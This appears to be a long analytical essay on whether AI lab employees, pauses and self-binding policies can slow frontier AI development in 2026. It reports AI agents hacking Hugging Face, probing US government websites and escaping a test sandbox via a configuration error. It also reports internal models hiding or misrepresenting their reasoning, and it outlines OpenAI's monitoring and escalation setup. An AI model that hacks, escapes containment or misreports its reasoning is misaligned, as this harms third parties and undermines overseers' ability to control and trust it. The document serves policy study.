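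Most of the celebrated dissenters were in a different position from the ten developers. Doctors could have stopped washing their hands if it hadn't helped. Tubman didn't share a goal with slaveholders, and the unilateralist's curse arises only among people who want the same thing. Petrov declined to set off an irreversible step. The case for conforming is strongest when an action can't be undone, its costs fall on everyone, and no one will check it afterwards, as with publishing the weights of a dangerous model. An employee who refuses to help publish them imposes no such risk, so the curse gives her little reason to defer. One reader of the post suggested the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which suits both sides fairly well.

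### Two physicists and the bomb

Early in 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction would be possible if each split uranium atom released enough neutrons. He asked the few groups measuring this to keep their results from Germany. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in March and again in April. Szilard and Fermi then saw no point in withholding their own results. Within days of the April paper, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German military about a possible new explosive.

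Szilard needed every group to stay silent, so one refusal was enough to defeat him. Physicists did better in 1940, when a committee under Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send it papers on uranium before printing them. The war had changed many minds by then, but authors now also had to get past a reviewer. Fermi's finding that graphite could be used to sustain a chain reaction stayed secret. German physicists got this wrong and turned to scarce heavy water, although historians disagree about how much that mattered. But the silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped covering fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

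Joseph Rotblat tried both silence and refusal. Bostrom and colleagues describe how he realised in 1939 that uranium might explode and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues, which helped start the British bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, and left at the end of 1944, once he knew Germany wasn't close to having one.

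Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, so they did not learn that one of them thought the project no longer had a purpose. The project lost one physicist out of thousands of staff and continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima eight months after he left. He had more influence afterwards through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

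### Refusing a task and resigning

Employees of AI companies face Rotblat's problem. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, describes it in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Many safety researchers feel that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Refusing a task stops it only if the company can't easily find someone else to do it.

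Some researchers are hard to replace. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of elite scientists had gained extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other companies, which need their specialised skills to keep improving their models. Pay packages for some of the most sought-after had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026). If several of these researchers refused at once, they could delay a project by months. Less famous employees have comparable power only where a procedure requires their signature.

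The leverage researchers have from being able to quit may not last. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks several American companies are on the verge of automating all of AI research and development. A company whose models do the research would lose less when a researcher quits.

In the same post, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the idea that stopping alone is pointless. He thinks it is no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, because the danger is so great and because each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. This is a stag hunt, so stopping works only if the others notice and share the fear. thezvi was not ready to agree with Irving, but was less sure about disagreeing than two weeks earlier.

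A person who resigns withdraws all of their work instead of one task, and can speak more freely, but may also take their skills to a competitor. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same research, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI lost a leading safety researcher but continued developing AI. When a company's most worried employees leave, fewer people remain inside to argue for caution.

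The resignation that drew the most attention was Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. His post passed 115 million views. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss him as talking up the company's value. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

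Coxon's departure prompted Benton, who was about to join the evaluation group METR, to explain his own. He argued that the public won't support slowing down while it can't see what is happening inside AI companies. Josh Engels, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also moved to independent safety work, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Such moves don't remove anything dangerous from a company's control, but they give outside reviewers people who know how the work is done and where to look.

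### Signing a letter

Signing a public letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it shows how many colleagues agree. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared in July 2026, according to a copy of its list made that day. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but 267 of those on the list, nearly a quarter, were anonymous.

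The signers asked only for help in developing tools to slow automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they didn't call for a pause. No signer promised to stop work if the tools weren't developed. The mild wording helped attract signers with much stronger views. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, said the text was probably close to the best that could get that level of agreement.

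OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI expected that the world might at some point need to pace AI, and offered to help build the tools to do so. Employees and executives at rival companies had now publicly told one another that they saw the same danger. That is useful information in a stag hunt, but a company can sincerely endorse future tools and still race until they exist.

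An earlier letter in 2026 addressed the problem of replacement. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers not to loosen their own restrictions. The signers were trying to keep the military from getting elsewhere what Anthropic had refused to provide, but OpenAI still agreed a contract with the Pentagon.

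### Signs of an effect

The clearest concession to staff in 2026 was about a political donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that he had no plans to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for light regulation of AI, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from employees. Brockman could give way without delaying a product or losing ground to a competitor, so we can't infer from this episode whether staff could win an argument about training.

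Decisions about training and release are harder to trace. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The models had become hard to contain in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit first. The sources were mostly anonymous, so outsiders can't tell what share of the staff they represent.

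An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic had delayed a model's pretraining to improve security. If this was the delay that Amodei announced six days later, the article can't have caused it, though the arguments inside the company that Mills described may have.

Other evidence suggests that staff concern has had little effect on the speed of development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. An accident had a more visible effect than any letter. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face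 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Pressure from staff can also stop a step without removing the danger. Some of the people Mills interviewed favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies. That would prevent customers from misusing them, but the model behind the Hugging Face attack was itself internal. As the Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

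### Reporting wrongdoing

An employee who knows of a hidden danger can tell someone with the power to act on it. She can do this while staying in her job, and replacing her doesn't undo the report. But any one employee can also disclose something that should stay secret, and the risk of this grows with the number who know it. Suppose 100 employees know something that would do harm if it became public, such as a way to defeat a model's safeguards. If each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, there is a 63% chance that it gets out.

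The same arithmetic helps when a company is hiding something the authorities need to know. If 20 employees know of it and each independently has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 88%. A mistaken report to a competent investigator also does less harm than mistakenly publishing a dangerous method, because the report wastes some of the investigator's time, while the method can't be recalled from the internet. A good reporting channel therefore lets one worried person raise the alarm without letting her decide alone what happens next. The investigator can ask her colleagues what they saw, and a board or regulator can weigh all the evidence.

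California has written such a channel into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company who have authority over them or the power to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. The ban on silencing contracts matters because, until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned.

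The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger may not qualify, and a contractor doesn't. A danger counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The protection doesn't extend to disclosures to journalists or the public, so it doesn't cover the people who spoke to Mills. An employee can sue if her company retaliates, but she may not win until long after the model has gone into use.

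Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, federal securities law protects its employees if they report that it has misled investors, which could include statements about safety. European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They extend to contractors and former staff, and allow public disclosure in some cases, such as imminent danger.

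All three depend on somebody having broken a rule, but much of what frightens AI researchers is legal. Hammond points out that no law expressly prohibits a company from letting AI systems improve their successors indefinitely and releasing the results. An employee who reported this to a regulator might have no breach to cite. Under the California act, she could still qualify for protection by showing a catastrophic danger, if the act covered her job. The attorney general could then seek fines for breaches of the act, but could not use it to order the company to stop.

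## Does one company's pause slow its rivals?

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back twice in 2026. Judging by the dates, most of their rivals seem to have carried on as before, neither slowing down because a competitor had shown it was willing to do so, nor using the time to catch up.

| Date in 2026 | Held back | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview off general sale | |
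| June 9 | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| By August 18 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | |
| By September 11 | | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| September 25 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
| October 12 | | Meta's Muse Wonder |
| October 23 | | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Mid-November | | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max |
| November to January | Anthropic delays pretraining and holds back general releases | |

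### A model kept off the market

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but didn't release it to the public because the model was unusually good at hacking. Axios reported that it could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar tool.

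The pause applied only to general release. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for weeks, and by June 4 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On June 9, nine weeks after revealing Mythos, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), described safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

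The restriction delayed general sales of Anthropic's best model by about two months, which in Carlsmith's terms was burning a lead. Anthropic probably had time to spare. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

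OpenAI drew a different lesson, arguing in a cybersecurity action plan that spring that such abilities would not stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. It wanted trusted defenders throughout society to have AI tools to protect themselves. The two companies moved closer in June. Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and about a week later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a similar memo, Gizmodo reported. But calling for coordination is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up two months of sales.

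The government had a more concrete effect. Mythos prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 less than three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, but it did so at the government's request. The export controls of that June applied to Anthropic itself, so a company that publicises a danger can't assume the resulting controls will apply only to its competitors.

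### OpenAI stops and restarts

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or reach the internet. It then cleared each type of work separately. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

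The attack was only part of the reason. On August 7, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

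Forlini described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development at this point, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* only requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI therefore had to address Astra's risks, but it could decide how much work had to stop and for how long.

During the slowdown, OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated systems, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research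 teams, who should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Before July, OpenAI reserved this kind of monitoring for the work it considered riskiest. The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools.

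OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model as opposed to adjusting its weights. Suppose a training run consisted entirely of monitored inference and OpenAI added no chips. A ten-week run would then take twelve weeks. That delay would be as long as the pause itself, and it would recur on the next run. Investigating the attack had cost a further $4 million to $15 million in computing, according to experts who spoke to Fortune.

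Rivals had little chance to match the two-week pause while it lasted. Altman had mentioned in late July that OpenAI had stopped some training, but the company did not explain what it had stopped until the pause was over. In August he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

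OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back only briefly. The model was on the market by September 11, five weeks after the company had raised the alarm about it. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many customers were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Altman had meanwhile talked with his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Around the same time, Amodei published his first essay on pacing and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access like an employee's, but he did not offer a matching pause.

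Two weeks later OpenAI stopped again, on its own. On September 25 it disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Within hours it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

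According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI later gave a more specific cause for the pause: in September, a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1, after a pause of less than a week. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems.

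OpenAI may have lost a product as well as time in the September pause. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) relayed reports that the company had scrapped the launch of a new model after its researchers raised safety concerns. But OpenAI had released another new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so any gap in its releases was short.

### The launches that continued

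Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba all launched models within two months of OpenAI's September pause. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12. Its announcement, *Muse Wonder* (October 2026), claimed state-of-the-art results on agentic tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days later. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it claimed could rival the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026).

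A frontier model takes months to train, so Meta and Moonshot must have done most of the work on their models before September 25. Their releases therefore aren't evidence that anyone took advantage of the pause. For the same reason, two months is too short to see whether a rival trains its next model more slowly, though it is long enough to see whether the rival postpones a launch or makes a promise.

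These launches did not threaten the leaders either. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic was OpenAI's most serious competitor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, so OpenAI's pauses probably had little to do with it.

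Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability without delaying the launch. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, after which it could no longer control the model. Filtering training data is therefore one of the few lasting forms of restraint available to a developer that publishes weights. It isn't clear whether Moonshot was following an American example or acting on its own concerns.

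The episode also suggests how quickly a withheld ability spreads. Four months after Anthropic kept Mythos off the market, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. Seven months after Anthropic's decision, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on a hacking test. The companies used different tests, so the results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos. But OpenAI's prediction in the spring that such abilities would spread was broadly right. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a few months to repair their software.

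### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic decided to move its next pretraining run from November to January, but kept its research and existing products running. Amodei also announced that the company would try out the 14-day waiting period and withhold new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. One reader of StanislavKrym's post on the delay pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That might slow the company for longer than six weeks.

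Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, having dipped below their $83 offering price the week before, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Investors may have admired the caution or judged the delay too small to matter.

Rivals have had only a few days to respond. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that within hours Altman was calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people. In a joint post, he and Brockman proposed that companies agree on such limits and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and noted that OpenAI had paused in September "at a real competitive cost". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,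 2026), the proposal left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had already published its scores. Anthropic published its own on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, although its co-founder Jared Kaplan argued there that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. The two companies had begun to compare figures within a week, faster than either had responded to the other's earlier pauses.

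### Copying, or reacting to the same events?

Anthropic's delay began within two months of OpenAI's September pause, so it is the best candidate for one company slowing down after another. The same reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had already had to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. He also suspected that Anthropic was less worried than before about Chinese companies catching up. If he is right, OpenAI's troubles made it easier for Anthropic to delay, because a company loses less ground by waiting when its closest rival has just waited too. In a stag hunt, one player's restraint should encourage another's in this way.

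But both companies were also responding to the same frightening events that summer. ABC News reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed autonomous hacks by their own models, although only OpenAI had a model escape from a closed test onto the internet. Both companies faced pressure from many of the same lawmakers, and employees at both had signed the same letter. They might have become more cautious at about the same time even if neither had known what the other was doing.

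Four cases from two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The periods after them also overlap. Meta's October launch, for example, came within two months of both of OpenAI's pauses. Nobody knows what Meta, Moonshot or Alibaba would have done if OpenAI had carried on. The pauses could also have led a rival to slow its research without outsiders knowing.

Anthropic's November delay is a better test than the others because no particular incident prompted it. If a competitor that hasn't had an accident postpones a training run before the end of January, imitation will be a more plausible explanation than it has been so far, though a new law or another company's accident could still be the cause.

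### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The two assessments are compatible because Amodei was comparing the delay with the few months that separate the leading American companies, while the forecasters were estimating how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive.

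Their model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train AI with the efficiency of the training methods. They use it to forecast when effective compute will reach the level needed for a milestone such as automating software engineering. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the forecasters now prefer to set that level by starting from how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from this speed-up, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, they will work 2 times as fast after one doubling and 3 times as fast after the next. Progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research.

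The estimate assumes that Anthropic postpones one pretraining run but continues its research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study waiting periods and explains that such measures have a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. A run that starts in January can also use any better methods discovered in the meantime.

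A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, gives a similar answer. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Waiting 42 days for the new model then sets research back by 42 × (s − 1)/s days. The setback is about 2.4 days if the new model makes research 6% faster, and 14 days if it makes research 50% faster. The delay therefore matters more when each new model is a large improvement on the last.

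The forecasts behind the estimate can change a lot in a few months. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, after METR estimated Anthropic's speed, all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figure of two to three days is therefore less precise than it looks, but delaying one run will set progress back by much less than six weeks as long as research continues.

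If its rivals kept working, even a company that stopped completely could delay dangerous capabilities by no more than its lead over the closest one. If Anthropic halted all its work for six weeks while a competitor four weeks behind carried on at its usual speed, those capabilities would arrive at most four weeks later than otherwise, and the competitor would develop them first. A company with a longer lead could gain more time for everyone by stopping alone.

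Six weeks is also short by Amodei's own standard. Gould and Bostock quote his argument that an extra "year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. But Anthropic's main stated aim was to gain time to improve its security and the new model's alignment. If the delay keeps somebody from stealing that model's weights, it will have been worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities.

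### The race to the top

Amodei has long relied on a slower way to influence competitors, which he calls the race to the top. One company adopts a good safety practice, and rivals match it because they compete for the same staff, customers and reputation. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and the public can use its risk analyses to demand more of all AI companies. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

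His main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When such candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The mechanism is plausible, given how fiercely companies compete for skilled researchers. But the essay's account doesn't identify any X or any company that changed its behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he suggests that candidates may praise X to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much X matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

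Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that competitors adopted. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and METR later compared twelve such policies. But governments were also pushing for them. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks. Anthropic gave the others a model to copy, but they might have written something similar without it.

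Something similar is happening with embedded evaluators. After Anthropic committed to admitting them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't always set the example, though. OpenAI published perplexity scores first, and Anthropic followed.

These practices may have spread because a company can publish a framework, admit an evaluator or release a test score without falling far behind its competitors. But matching a six-week delay would use up a large part of a typical lead. Recruits and customers can reward a company for caution, but the reward may not be enough to make up for a long delay.

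Amodei admits that the strategy also has a drawback. He thinks the race to the top works best for the company in front, because it has more influence over the others, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. A leader shows competitors what is possible, and its techniques spread. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed led the AI Futures forecasters to expect automated AI research in 2027. Although changing a forecast doesn't change the date, the estimate suggests that Anthropic has brought dangerous capabilities closer by much more than a delay of two or three days can undo.

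Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that this encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. If competitors copied them perfectly, he argues, the industry would still be unsafe and would have reached dangerous capabilities sooner. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could keep some of the benefit while doing less to speed up the field.

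Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. They also disagree about how safe careful engineering can make AI. If good practice can make the risks very small, as Amodei believes, then spreading it is worth some acceleration. If it can't, the leader's example mainly helps everyone reach the danger faster. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

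## Can a company bind itself in advance?

A company that expects to be tempted to release a dangerous model can promise in advance to hold it back. Before the model exists, the company doesn't know whether it will be ahead of its competitors or behind them. It hasn't yet spent billions on the model, and it has time to build safeguards that would make holding back unnecessary. Once the model is ready, managers can see what a delay would cost, but the harm a delay might prevent is still uncertain.

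Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. The plan worked because the Sirens were unmistakable, the sailors held to his first order, and he couldn't undo the knots. A company's promise likewise needs a trigger clear enough for people to agree when it applies, an enforcer other than the managers who are tempted to break it, and a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it.

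With the illustrative values for Carlsmith's race, a developer whose rival rushes gets a payoff of 0.35 by rushing too and 0.20 by holding back. It will keep a promise to hold back in that situation only if breaking the promise lowers its payoff by more than 0.15, whether through fines or the loss of customers, staff or trust. A penalty of 0.05 still helps, because the developer then needs to be only 31% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 46%, to prefer holding back itself.

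One developer's promise to hold back can stop the race if the penalty for breaking it is large enough to guarantee that the developer keeps it. A rival with the same fears does better by holding back once it knows that the first developer will. But a rival that isn't worried will rush anyway, leaving the first developer with a payoff of 0.20. The first developer can avoid this by promising to hold back only if the rival does. In a stag hunt, however, it already prefers to do that, so the conditional promise does little except let the rival know about this preference.

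### From a pause to a list of plans

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that a model needed once it reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Following the policy meant pausing training or delaying release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who also doubts the race to the top, quotes this passage in his long critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

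*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the policy's original exception widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then argue for regulation to the US government.

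Anthropic's board could amend the policy whenever it chose, but many people still took the pause to be firm, and the company's staff encouraged that belief. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would stop, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". thezvi reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast.

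Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) most drastically in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. For each capability threshold, the policy now lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it thinks every developer should do. It says of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. On its own, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, records of all its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and published reports. Under the much higher industry-wide standard, a developer should make a strong argument that no team, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, even the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards,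 as Williams and Freund stress, but withdrew its promise to have stronger ones in place before going further.

### When Anthropic still undertakes to delay

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to wait. It describes three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
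| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The commitment that applies when a company is in the lead amounts to what Carlsmith calls burning the lead. The commitment that applies when competitors are careful is the kind of conditional promise that suits a stag hunt. Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless. Racing does the most damage in that case, which may also be the most likely one because the leading companies are so close together. Anthropic also has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it can go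 ahead when it is unsure. It concedes in the appendix that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 but did not change these undertakings. In April it added a sentence confirming that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

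Most of the revision concerns the definition of "highly capable", which determines whether either promise to delay applies. Under version 3.4, a model has to cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI capabilities doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year of doubled progress would need an 81-fold gain. The July version adds that progress at a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI's help.

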